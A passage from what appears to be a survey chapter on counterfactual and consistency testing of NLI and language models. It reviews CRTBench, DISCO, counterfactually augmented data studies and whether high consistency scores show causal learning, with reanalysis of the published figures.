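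Gu and Chen (2026) include both label-changing and label-preserving edits in each question family in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, CRTBench, has 350 families of five questions. In one family, the base question gives the premises that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The second version replaces the rule with its logically equivalent contrapositive, "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". The third asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. The fourth rewords the base question slightly, and the fifth asks "Is the ground not wet?", which reverses the answer.

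Gu and Chen ran the test in April 2026. Each middle row of the table shows the share of families in which a model got both the base question and that row's version right.

| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base question | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Base and rewording | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Base and negated question (answer reverses) | 94.6% | 98.6% | 99.1% |
| Base and double negation | 84.6% | 93.1% | 98.0% |
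| Base and contrapositive | 72.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% |
| All five versions | 60.3% | 86.6% | 96.9% |

The third row is close to a consistency score on counterfactual pairs, except that the answer "cannot be determined" stays the same when the question is negated. GPT-5.4-mini does well on it, so a test made only of these pairs would not have revealed the model's trouble with the contrapositive, where the answer shouldn't change. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which tested eighteen models on other questions, also reports cases of models accepting a conditional statement but denying its contrapositive.

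Gu and Chen describe the difference between 98.9% and 60.3% as a gap between accuracy and consistency, but the 98.9% covers only the base questions. The published percentages imply that GPT-5.4-mini got at least 1,583 of all 1,750 questions right, or about 90.5%. If a model with that accuracy made its errors at random, it would get all five questions right in about 61% of families, so the observed 60.3% is what you would expect from its accuracy over all the versions. The benchmark instead shows that some equivalent versions are much harder for this model than others. Using the contrapositive takes an extra reasoning step, so the failures there may reflect difficulty more than sensitivity to wording.

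*FormInv*, a study of paraphrased mathematics problems, makes a similar point about comparing models. The models' consistency ranged from 50% to 82%, mostly because small differences in accuracy compound over about six paraphrases. Consistency was still about 9 points higher than independent errors would produce, because failures clustered on particular theorems. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) goes further and treats stability as a by-product of being good at the task. This has to be true at very high accuracy, because a model that gets every version right is necessarily stable.

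More reasoning didn't always help on CRTBench. At a high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4-mini completed 85.4% of families, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 50% to 94% on families built around nested negation and fell from 92% to 20% on families about words like "all" and "some". On the "all" and "some" families, it answered "cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 questions, all of which counted as wrong. Some of these answers may be defensible, because in modern formal logic "all unicorns are white" doesn't imply that any unicorn exists. A model that reasons carefully may therefore answer "cannot be determined" when asked whether some unicorns are white.

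### What training on DISCO's edits changed

Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large (about 355 million parameters) on several mixtures of data. Their main baseline was a random sample of 100,000 SNLI items. To this they added DISCO's 75,000 items, which are based on SNLI premises that GPT-3 edited and a second model filtered. For comparison, other mixtures added 8,330 items from Kaushik and colleagues' human edits or about 92,000 from Tailor, an earlier system for generating edits. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with WANLI as the baseline and also trained one model on DISCO's data alone. Training data with such edits added is called counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

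They tested each model on seven robustness sets, three OOD sets and three sets of counterfactual pairs. The robustness sets were the hypothesis-only, word-comparison, lexical and swap tests, HANS, and a large set that combines Naik and colleagues' distraction and noise items. The table shows the averages, with sensitivity multiplied by 100.

| | SNLI sample | SNLI sample + DISCO | WANLI | WANLI + DISCO |
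|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 71.0 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 75.1 |
| OOD accuracy | 76.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Consistency | 47.1 | 55.2 | 34.6 | 52.7 |
| Sensitivity | 58.6 | 64.9 | 44.9 | 57.6 |

These figures aren't simple averages of the individual results, which for the first two columns would be 74.8 and 79.9 for robustness and 49.8 and 57.4 for consistency. Weighting each set by its size reproduces all the published averages. With that weighting, Naik and colleagues' items make up 63% of the robustness score, so it depends mainly on added phrases and misspellings. Weighting matters less for the gains, which are 5.1 points for robustness and 7.5 for consistency with simple averages, compared with 6.5 and 8.1 as published.

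The choice of model probably explains another discrepancy. The abstract gives the gain in consistency as 10% and the introduction gives 8%, both meaning percentage points. The 8% matches the 8.1 points in the table. The 10% fits the model trained on DISCO's data alone, whose weighted consistency is 56.9%, or 9.8 points above the SNLI sample.

Adding DISCO's data to the SNLI sample raised the score on all ten robustness and OOD sets, by between 1.1 and 8.4 points. For comparison, Liu and colleagues report that a RoBERTa-large trained directly on MultiNLI scored 92.4% on lexical inference, 88.6% on swapped sentences and 80.0% on HANS. The model trained on SNLI and DISCO reached 92.1% and 88.4% on the first two but only 70.1% on HANS.

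Some of the gains may come from the original SNLI items rather than the edits. By Chen and colleagues' formula, the DISCO set includes both, and they picked those originals because models find them ambiguous. No comparison model was trained on the same originals without the edits. MNLI-hard and the stress and swap tests, which use MultiNLI sentences, may also not be fully out-of-distribution. The model that filtered the edits had trained on MultiNLI, so some information about that dataset could have reached the final model through the choice of edits. Each score in the table is the best of five training runs, so the results don't show how much the scores vary from run to run.

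### Where the measures disagree

The individual scores are less uniform than the averages. The last three columns show consistency on Kaushik and colleagues' human edits and on GPT-3's edits of SNLI-hard and WANLI items.

| Training data | HANS | Naik stress tests | Human-edited pairs | SNLI-hard pairs | WANLI pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI sample | 65.8 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 51.1 | 39.3 |
| SNLI sample + Tailor | 55.8 | 62.7 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 23.7 |
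| SNLI sample + human CAD | 65.5 | 71.3 | 63.6 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| SNLI sample + DISCO | 70.1 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 60.3 | 47.7 |
| WANLI | 89.4 | 56.5 | 30.5 | 27.0 | 42.1 |
| WANLI + DISCO | 87.4 | 68.6 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 42.8 |
| DISCO alone | 70.7 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 63.1 | 48.3 |

Tailor's data raised consistency on the SNLI-hard pairs by 4.5 points, but the same model did worse than the baseline on the other two sets of pairs and on all ten robustness and OOD sets, falling from 78.0% to 64.1% on one part of MNLI-hard. This is the clearest case in Chen and colleagues' experiment where the companion tests show that a consistency score is misleading.

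The WANLI model has the best HANS score in the table and the worst consistency on the first two sets of pairs. A model can evidently avoid HANS's syntactic shortcuts and still respond incorrectly to other edits. The WANLI model's poor consistency may come partly from unfamiliarity with SNLI, including the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. It scored only 65.6% on ordinary hard SNLI items, compared with 82.0% for the model trained on the SNLI sample.

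DISCO's largest gains in consistency could owe much to ordinary adaptation to SNLI. Adding its SNLI-based data to WANLI raised consistency by 34.4 points on the human-edited pairs and 32.2 on the SNLI-hard pairs, but by only 0.7 on the WANLI pairs. Accuracy on hard SNLI items rose from 65.6% to 82.8%. If errors fell at random and the edited versions were as easy as the originals, this increase alone would raise consistency by about 25 points. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute the small gain on the WANLI pairs to the difference between the WANLI and DISCO training sets. Adding DISCO's data also lowered the HANS score by two points but raised the score on Naik and colleagues' tests by twelve.

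Sensitivity and consistency diverge most on the WANLI pairs. Adding human CAD to the SNLI sample lowered sensitivity from 51.3 to 34.6 but raised consistency from 39.3% to 42.8%. The model trained on DISCO alone had the highest consistency on these pairs, 48.3%, but a sensitivity of only 41.9. A decline in sensitivity may have been an improvement here, although Chen and colleagues treat higher sensitivity as better. In a set of 100 pairs, each pair can add at most one point to sensitivity, so the pairs that the baseline got right account for at most 39.3 of its 51.3 points. The other 12 must come from pairs on which it changed its prediction and got at least one answer wrong. The baseline therefore responded wrongly to at least 12% of the edits. A model could lose sensitivity by making fewer of these wrong changes, or by becoming less confident.

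Another problem is that GPT-3 wrote the edits in DISCO's training data and also those in the SNLI-hard and WANLI test pairs, which together have 81% of the weight in the average. A model trained on tens of thousands of GPT-3's edits might learn what sort of phrase GPT-3 tends to write for each label. This could raise the score, but only on pairs where it leads to the label that human workers chose.

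The human-edited pairs are a better check because GPT-3 had no part in them. Adding DISCO's data to the SNLI sample raised consistency on these pairs by 5.0 points, compared with 9.2 and 8.4 on the other two sets. The shared generator may have inflated the gains on those two sets, but wrong labels among the human edits also leave less room for improvement. The source of the test pairs also affects the comparison with human CAD. DISCO's data led by 6.2 and 4.9 points on the pairs that GPT-3 had edited, but by only 0.5 on those that people had edited, where human CAD had the advantage of a shared source. The DISCO set was also about nine times as large as the human CAD set.

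The 5-point gain is still good evidence that training on GPT-3's edits helps with edits that people wrote. With 1,600 pairs, the gain is nearly three times the standard error that two separate tests would have. Higher accuracy on the originals can't explain much of the gain on the SNLI-hard pairs, because accuracy rose only from 82.0% to 84.1% on the set those pairs come from. The model must have improved mainly on the edited versions. Pairs edited by neither GPT-3 nor Kaushik and colleagues' workers would give a fairer estimate of how far that improvement extends.

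## Does training on pairs teach the task or the edits?

Adding DISCO's edits to the training data made models more consistent, but the test pairs contained similar edits. A model could improve on such pairs by learning which properties of a text determine its label, or by learning how editors usually change a label. Experiments that train a model on one kind of edit and test it on another help separate these possibilities, and suggest that both kinds of learning occur.

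### Early gains

Kaushik and colleagues trained several classifiers on film reviews, then tested them on original reviews and on the crowd workers' revisions, which reverse the verdict. The table gives the results for a Bi-LSTM, a small neural network that reads a text in both directions. This one had no earlier training on other text.

| Training reviews | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on revisions |
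|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| 1,700 revisions | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| 19,000 originals | 86.3% | 68.0% |

Doubling the number of originals raised accuracy on revisions by only four points, so the jump to 92.0% came from the revisions. Simple word-based classifiers trained on originals alone associated "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. The editors reversed each verdict but left the genre alone, so in the combined data "horror" appears about equally often with both labels and no longer helps predict the label.

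BERT's pretraining on a large amount of text gave it a better starting point. Trained on 3,400 originals, it scored 90.2% on originals and 86.1% on revisions. Trained on 1,700 of each, it scored 88.5% and 95.1%, a loss of 1.7 points on originals and a gain of nine on revisions.

Training on both original and edited film reviews also helped with other kinds of text. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after this training and 80.0% after training on the same number of originals, while naive Bayes gained 15.7 points. But the test sets for these other kinds of text had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a classifier could gain by predicting the more common label more often. When the researchers later balanced the test sets, the Amazon gains shrank to 3.3 points for BERT and 4.3 for naive Bayes. Most of the other gains shrank too, though BERT's gain on Twitter posts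 grew from 3.6 to 10.2 points.

### Why pairs should help

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) offer a simple causal model of these gains. In it, a review's opinion of the film, x₁, determines its label, while its genre, x₂, has no effect on the label. A hidden cause influences both x₁ and x₂, so they are correlated. If x₁ is measured exactly, a linear regression gives x₂ no weight, because genre adds no information about the label once the opinion is known.

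If the measurement of x₁ is noisy, genre provides additional information about the opinion. Suppose every effect in the model has strength 1 and every independent source of variation has variance 1. With exact measurement, the weights on opinion and genre are 1 and 0. Measurement noise with variance 1 changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and noise with variance 3 makes both one third. The researchers argue that a network trained on limited data represents text imperfectly, which has a similar effect even though the text itself isn't noisy in this sense.

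Counterfactual editing removes the correlation between genre and label, because each review appears once with its own opinion and once with the opposite opinion, while the genre stays the same. The regression therefore gives genre no weight, even when the measurement of x₁ is noisy.

To test the model, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues replaced words in the training reviews with random ones. If the edited words correspond to x₁, replacing them should make a classifier rely on spurious features and do worse on other kinds of review. Replacing the unedited words should make it rely more on the edited ones and do better on those reviews. When the researchers replaced all the edited words, a word-based SVM lost about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 on Yelp reviews of businesses. When they replaced the unedited words instead, it lost about 10 points on film reviews but gained 1.5 on Yelp.

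BERT fits the prediction less well. Scrambling the edited words lowered its score on Yelp by 31.4 points, but scrambling the unedited words also lowered it by 13.6. Some of that smaller drop may come from training on text that is mostly nonsense, since the unedited words make up most of a review. The unedited words may also contain real evidence of opinion, which would be expected since two editors rarely changed the same words. The causal model has only one feature that determines the label, so it can't represent cases where opinion appears in several places in a review and the editor changes only some of them.

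### A comparison with ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether training on edited NLI items improves generalization more than training on the same number of ordinary ones, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained RoBERTa-base on three datasets: 8,300 items from Kaushik and colleagues' dataset (1,700 originals and the rest edits), 8,300 ordinary SNLI items, and the 1,700 originals alone. They trained 20 models in each round, varying the training settings, and tested them on about 20,000 MultiNLI items.

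Adding the edits to the 1,700 originals helped, but the resulting models did no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary items. Joshi and He's *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* reports a similar comparison, in which BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI after training on the augmented data and 59.7% after training on ordinary SNLI. RoBERTa scored 70.0% with the augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary SNLI, so the edits seem to have been less useful to the model with more extensive pretraining.

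Huang and colleagues suggest that lexical variety may explain why adding edits to the small set improved results but did not beat training on ordinary data. Minimal edits repeat most of the original text. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, about twice as many as the originals alone but only 70% as many as the ordinary set. They see no obvious reason to collect edits as training data if writing an edit takes as long as writing a new item, but they still recommend edits for testing.

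Kaushik and colleagues' own NLI results show where the edits did help. The table gives BERT's accuracy on ordinary SNLI items and on two kinds of revised items.

| Training data | Original items | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 originals and edits | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

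On revised premises, a model trained on a small set that included edits beat one trained on sixty times as much ordinary data. The hypothesis alone is of little use in that test, and the edited training data was built the same way. A classifier trained only on the hypotheses of the augmented data scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI, while one trained on the same number of ordinary hypotheses scored 60.2%. The edits therefore removed much of what a model could learn from the hypothesis alone. This improved the training data, even though it brought no advantage on MultiNLI.

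MultiNLI may understate the improvement, because some of SNLI's shortcuts also work there and a model that stops using them loses points. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues make a similar point about sentiment: an association learned from book reviews could still hold for audiobooks. But shared shortcuts don't explain Huang and colleagues' result on the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. That test penalizes a shortcut directly, and the models trained on edits did worse on it than models trained on either of the other two sets.

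### When editors change only some of what matters

Joshi and He explain how accurate edits can do harm. In their example, the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows. Changing "eating" to "drinking" turns it into a contradiction. In this pair, "two" appears once with each label, so a simple word-counting classifier learns to ignore it. But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, which the classifier would miss.

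In a linear model of this argument, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has robust features with mean yμᵣ and spurious features with mean yμₛ, plus independent noise. The relation between spurious features and the label may change at test time, but this can't be detected from the training data, so regression uses both kinds of feature. If μᵣ and μₛ both have length 1 and the noise has variance 1, the weights are μᵣ/3 and μₛ/3. A predictor that ignores spurious features, which Joshi and He call the invariant predictor, has weights μᵣ/2 and 0.

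Now suppose an editor changes every robust feature by subtracting 2yμᵣ. This shifts their mean to that of the opposite label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Every original with label y now has a copy with the same spurious features and label −y. Across the combined data, the spurious features are therefore unrelated to the label, and regression recovers the invariant predictor exactly.

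If the editor changes only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones also appear once with each label. They too lose their relation to the label in the combined data, so regression gives them no weight. Nothing in the data then distinguishes them from spurious features.

Whether such edits are worse than none depends on how much of the robust signal they cover. Let m be the squared length of the edited part of μᵣ, so m runs from 0 (no robust features edited) to 1 (all of them). Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference from the invariant predictor's output, on test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label. Training without edits gives an error of 1/6, and partial edits give a higher error whenever m is below about 0.767 (their Proposition 1).

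However, one step of the proof mistakenly omits the test-time correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which both follow the label. Including it gives an error of (1 − m)/(2(1 + m)), which exceeds 1/6 when m is below 0.5. At m = 0.3 the error is 0.27, worse than training without edits, while at m = 0.7 it is 0.09, which is better. The published threshold would class both cases as harmful. The correction doesn't change the main conclusion that edits covering too little of the signal do more harm than good.

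### Training on one kind of edit, testing on another

Real editors vary what they change, and training sets usually include many unpaired items, so the model's worst case may be rare in practice. To test this, Joshi and He sorted Kaushik and colleagues' NLI edits into six perturbation types. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edits of a single type, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI items. Each column of the table is a test set of originals and their edits of one type.

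| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantifier changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

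Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions from 74.9% to 79.3% but lowered it on negation edits from 69.3% to 55.0%. Accuracy on deletions also improved, which makes sense because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred better. Joshi and He attribute this to the breadth of the category, which can include single-word replacements.

The table exaggerates the harm because its ordinary SNLI sample happened to produce unusually high accuracy. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five different samples of the training data, average accuracy after ordinary training was lower on every test. Models trained on word or phrase replacements were now more accurate than ordinarily trained models on all six types. Training on word replacements raised accuracy by 6.8 points on that type and by 1.1 to 3.4 points on the others, so some of the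 benefit carried over. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy on four of the six types, including a 9.0-point drop on negation, though that is only about seven answers on an 80-item test.

Adding ordinary data also reduced the harm. In another experiment, each training set had 7,000 items, of which only a tenth were edits, all of one type. Training on the set with insertions gave the same accuracy on negation edits as training on ordinary data alone, 77.25%. The advantage on edits of the type seen in training also shrank, to less than a percentage point for insertions.

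A test on BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, showed a similar contrast between broad and narrow edits. Training on word replacements raised accuracy on all five types of edit tested. Training on negation edits raised accuracy on other negation edits by 10 points but lowered it by two to three points on word and phrase replacements. These results are in the direction the linear model predicts, because insertion and negation edits probably cover less of what can decide a label than replacements do.

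### Shortcuts that editors introduce

Editors can also create or strengthen a spurious pattern. Joshi and He found that most NLI hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were contradictions in the original items, and that the share was even higher once they included the edits. The share rose because workers often used negation to write contradictions. Kaushik and colleagues list "no" among the ten words that workers inserted most often to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction.

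On the stress test with "and false is not true", models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, compared with 57.5% for models trained on the same number of ordinary items. On natural MultiNLI items whose hypotheses contain a negation word but aren't contradictions, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%, respectively. Together with Huang and colleagues' result, this is good evidence that the edits strengthened the shortcut of predicting contradiction from negation words, even though they weakened hypothesis-only shortcuts in general.

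The evidence about word overlap is weaker. Hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the premise are more often entailed in the edited data than in the originals, which could encourage a model to treat overlap as entailment. But models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on the HANS items where this assumption gives the wrong answer, so the test couldn't show much further harm.

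### Is variety the cure?

If the problem is that the edits change too few kinds of feature, more varied edits should help. Joshi and He began with insertions and added one type of edit at a time, keeping the training set at 1,400 items. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose as they added types. However, they started with the type that transferred worst, so part of the rise may have come from replacing insertions with more useful edits. Adding the types in random orders would separate the two effects.

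More edits from the same workers don't necessarily add variety. Edited NLI data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 items. On BoolQ, adding more edited data lowered performance on a different reading test. Joshi and He suspect the model overfit to the types of edits in the dataset.

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer et al., 2022) tried larger edits instead. A language model tuned to the opposite sentiment rewrote sentences from film reviews, keeping each one's main concepts, such as "movie" or "plot devices", but not necessarily its wording. The table compares RoBERTa models that were each trained on 8,173 sentences. In the lower two rows, 2,203 of these are edits.

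| Training data | Worker-edited reviews | Expert-edited reviews | SST-2 | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92.1 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Human minimal edits | 96.1 | 92.8 | 91.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Looser rewrites | 94.8 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |

Training on human minimal edits cut errors on edited reviews by about half, whether workers or experts had edited them. It cut errors by only 16% on Amazon reviews and 11% on Twitter, and errors on Yelp rose slightly. Training on the looser rewrites helped less on edited reviews and did about as well as training on human edits on Amazon and Yelp. It did better than human edits on SST-2, another set of film reviews, but that result is hard to interpret because the language model that wrote the rewrites had been tuned on SST-2, including its test sentences.

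These results don't test variety directly. The looser rewrites were less varied than human edits by one measure, the share of two-word sequences that are distinct (0.45 compared with 0.49). More freedom also wasn't always better. When Howard and colleagues compared rewrites of the same sentences, those closer to the original gave slightly better results on edited reviews and on Amazon. Only about half of the 50 rewrites that the researchers checked had actually changed the sentiment, which is a serious labeling problem.

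In another experiment, they increased the number of rewrites from 4,732 to 7,489. Accuracy on the expert-edited reviews kept rising, but accuracy on Amazon reviews levelled off. Someone who tracked only the edited reviews would have concluded that the model was still learning something general about sentiment.

*PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the human edits but changes how the model learns from them. Standard training rewards a classifier for raising its score on the original text and lowering it on the edited version. Unedited features contribute equally to both scores, so giving them more weight helps with one text and hurts with the other, while giving the edited features more weight helps with both. *PairCFR* therefore adds a contrastive objective, which pulls together the model's internal representations of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with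 different labels. This objective compares each text with its edited version and also with unrelated texts, which differ from it in many more features.

Four models trained this way beat the alternatives on three of the four out-of-distribution sets for sentiment, and likewise for NLI, though some improvements were slight. In Joshi and He's linear model, this shouldn't work, because robust features that no editor changes are unrelated to the label throughout the combined data. But real edits vary from pair to pair, so one editor may change a feature that another leaves alone. A different training objective may make better use of that variety, but it can't add kinds of edits that the data lacks.

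### Recent training sets

More recent work often uses a large language model to write the edits and trains a smaller model on them. *COFFEQA* (2026), which applies counterfactuals to question answering, reports that fine-tuning large language models on such edits has received limited attention. RoBERTa benefited less than BERT from edited NLI data, so models with much more pretraining may benefit even less, but two models are weak evidence for that prediction.

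*SALAD* (2025) combines machine-written edits with a contrastive objective, but its NLI edits are limited by design to turning entailment into contradiction and the reverse, so they include none that make an item neutral, such as removing a detail from the premise. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) compares BERT trained on 500 items with BERT trained on the same 500 plus an edited version of each. The second model gets twice as much data, so a gain could come from the extra text, as it may have in Huang and colleagues' smallest comparison.

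In Román Jaimes' experiment, described earlier, the training and test edits were closely matched. GPT-5 mini wrote both from the same instructions, and the same ranking of telltale phrases determined which SNLI items it edited. Training on these pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in a fresh sample of ordinary items on each pass through the data limited the loss to one point. Consistency was 81.0% with or without the ordinary items.

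Neither set has edits with "neutral" as the target label, so every neutral item is an original. A model that learned to recognize GPT-5 mini's style could rule out "neutral" for any edited premise, which would raise its test score. The study didn't test other kinds of edit or data from outside SNLI, so it can't show how much of the 17.5-point gain in consistency depends on such regularities.

### Consistency on familiar edits

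Joshi and He report accuracy over both members of each pair, which sets bounds on consistency. The model trained on insertions got 79.3% of items right on the insertion test, so its consistency there was at least 58.6% if each item belongs to one pair. On the negation test it got 55.0% right, so its consistency was at most 55.0%. Someone who tested this model only on insertions would therefore have overestimated its consistency on negation, regardless of how its errors were distributed among the pairs.

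A model can score high on familiar edits for two reasons. It may have learned a feature that decides the label but neglected others that its training edits never changed, in which case it will fail on pairs that change those others. Or it may have learned a trace of the editing, such as a negation word or the style of a particular language model. The matched label-preserving edits discussed earlier can reveal that a model relies on such a trace, but only pairs with unfamiliar edits can reveal the features it neglects.

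Researchers who train on pairs can check for neglected features with little extra work by leaving one perturbation type out of the training data and reporting consistency on it separately. They also need a comparison model trained on the same number of ordinary items, preferably over several samples, because a single sample made word replacements look harmful in Joshi and He's first experiment. Outsiders usually can't tell which kinds of edit a commercial language model has seen in training. Its training data may include published contrast sets or generated pairs like them, so newly written pairs with several kinds of edit are a safer test.

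## Does a high score show that a model learned causal structure?

The step from a consistency score to causal learning is a short argument:

1. A model that relies on spurious features gets at least one member of each counterfactual pair wrong.
2. This model gets both members of most pairs right.
3. So it doesn't rely on spurious features.
4. So it relies on the features that determine the label, and has learned the causal structure of the task.

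Published versions of the opening claim differ in how much the model must rely on spurious features. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* applies the claim to a predictor that relies "solely" on spurious correlations. Chen and colleagues, who cite that work, apply it to a model that relies "heavily" on spurious features, and they claim only that such a model will probably fail. The claim about sole reliance can be proved for spurious features that the edit leaves unchanged. The claim about heavy reliance can be false, but the argument depends on it because few trained models use only spurious features.

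### What a correct pair proves

Divide each input into a part u that the edit leaves unchanged and a part e that it changes. The original is then (u, e), with label y, and the edited version is (u, e′), with a different label y′. Suppose that a predictor f uses only the unchanged part, so that its answer is some function g(u). Then

f(u, e) = g(u) = f(u, e′).

A single answer can't match two different labels, so the predictor gets at least one member of every pair wrong. Its consistency is zero and its accuracy is at most 50%. The hypothesis-only classifiers described earlier are a special case where u is the hypothesis.

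The proof assumes that the predictor always gives the same answer to the same text, but a language model may sample its answers. Say it answers y with probability p and y′ with probability q. If the model ignores the edit, p and q are the same for both members of the pair, so its chance of getting both right in separate runs is p × q. This can't exceed 1/4, because p + q can't exceed 1. A model that gives each label half the time could therefore reach 25% consistency without using the edited text.

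A deterministic model that gets even one pair right must have used something in the edited text. This is a causal finding about the model, because the tester changed one part of the input and the output changed as a result. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) used edits in this way. A classifier that doesn't see the premise gets the edited items wrong by design, but models given the full input got most of them right, so they evidently used the premise.

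A model can use the edited text and still rely heavily on the unchanged text. For example, a model might add up two cues and answer "entailment" if the total is positive and "contradiction" if it is negative. The deciding cue, which the edit reverses, adds or subtracts 1, and a spurious cue in the unchanged text adds or subtracts 0.9. If the spurious cue favours entailment, the edit moves the total from 1.9 to −0.1, and the model gets both answers right. It also gets both right if the spurious cue favours contradiction, so its consistency is 100%, although almost half of the weight is on the spurious cue.

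Now suppose the wording is subtler and the deciding cue counts for only 0.8. The edit moves the total from 1.7 to 0.1, which is still positive, so the answer doesn't change and consistency falls from 100% to zero. The model's probabilities on the first set of pairs would have given some warning. With the usual logistic conversion, totals of 1.9 and −0.1 give the correct labels probabilities of 87% and 52%.

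### A cue that changes with the edit

The zero-score proof doesn't cover cues in the edited text, such as an inserted "not". A small classifier shows how far such cues can go. It applies three rules in order:

1. If the premise contains "not", answer "contradiction".
2. Otherwise, if any word of the hypothesis is missing from the premise, answer "neutral".
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment".

Given the premise "A black dog is now chasing a cat" and the hypothesis "A black dog is chasing a cat", the classifier correctly predicts entailment. The table shows its answers after four edits to the premise.

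| Kind of edit | Edited premise | Correct label | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A black dog is not chasing a cat. | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Word replaced | A black animal is now chasing a cat. | Neutral | Neutral |
| Word deleted | A dog is now chasing a cat. | Neutral | Neutral |
| Words reordered | A cat is now chasing a black dog. | Contradiction | Entailment |

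A reader who doesn't assume that both sentences describe one scene might call the last item neutral, but "entailment" is wrong either way.

Suppose that a test applies the first three edits to 1,000 items of this form. The classifier completes all 3,000 pairs, and the exact 95% confidence interval for its consistency has a lower bound above 99.8%. Its consistency on reordered pairs is zero because, as the proof shows, it uses only which words occur, and reordering doesn't change them. The confidence interval applies only to pairs of the same three kinds, so testing another 3,000 of them wouldn't expose the problem, but testing a single reordered pair would. Joshi and He found a milder form of this problem in trained models with their cross-tests.

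The classifier has captured part of the task's causal structure, because the word "not" and the missing words do change the label in these sentences. The four-step argument leaves out this possibility.

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built an NLI dataset that a model can solve without understanding the sentences. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, so that the two words together determine the label. If the hypothesis contains B, for example, A in the premise means entailment, C means contradiction and E means neutral. A classifier that sees only one of the sentences does no better than guessing, while one that sees both can label every pair correctly from the code words alone.

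They designed this example to warn that a dataset can still contain shortcuts even when partial-input baselines fail on it. The warning applies equally to counterfactual pairs. If an editor changes the premise's code word from A to C, the edit is minimal and changes the label, but a model that reads only code words still gets the pair right.

Feng and colleagues also found a weaker pattern of this kind in real data. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.1% on SNLI. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first classifier's errors. Given the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera", the second classifier correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because people in captions usually smile at cameras. If an editor changed "smiling at the camera" to "crying in a stroller" in the premise, the noun would change along with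 the boy's expression, and the classifier could get the pair right from the noun. Last nouns can't explain a high consistency score with a gain of only 4.5 points, but they are only one of many possible cues.

This is why Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". They describe a score on such sets as an upper bound on how closely a model matches the correct labels near the test items. They note that ordinary test sets, adversarial examples and stress tests have the same limitation. Testing for more shortcuts helps, but Feng and colleagues argue that nobody can list them all. Anyone who could write every necessary test would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

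A high score does not prove that a model learned causal structure, but it can make this more likely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that before the test there is a 30% chance that a model uses the properties that determine the label. If it does, it will pass. Otherwise it uses some shortcut, and the edits expose 80% of the possible shortcuts. A pass then raises the 30% to 68%. Testing a thousand more pairs of the same kind would barely change this, because a model whose shortcut passed the first test would also pass the second. Passing a new kind of edit that exposes half of the remaining shortcuts would raise it to 81%. The variety of edits can therefore matter more than the number of pairs.

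### Which features count as spurious?

If every feature is either spurious or causal, ruling out the spurious ones leaves only the causal ones. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish the two, and under one prominent definition the argument's first claim is false.

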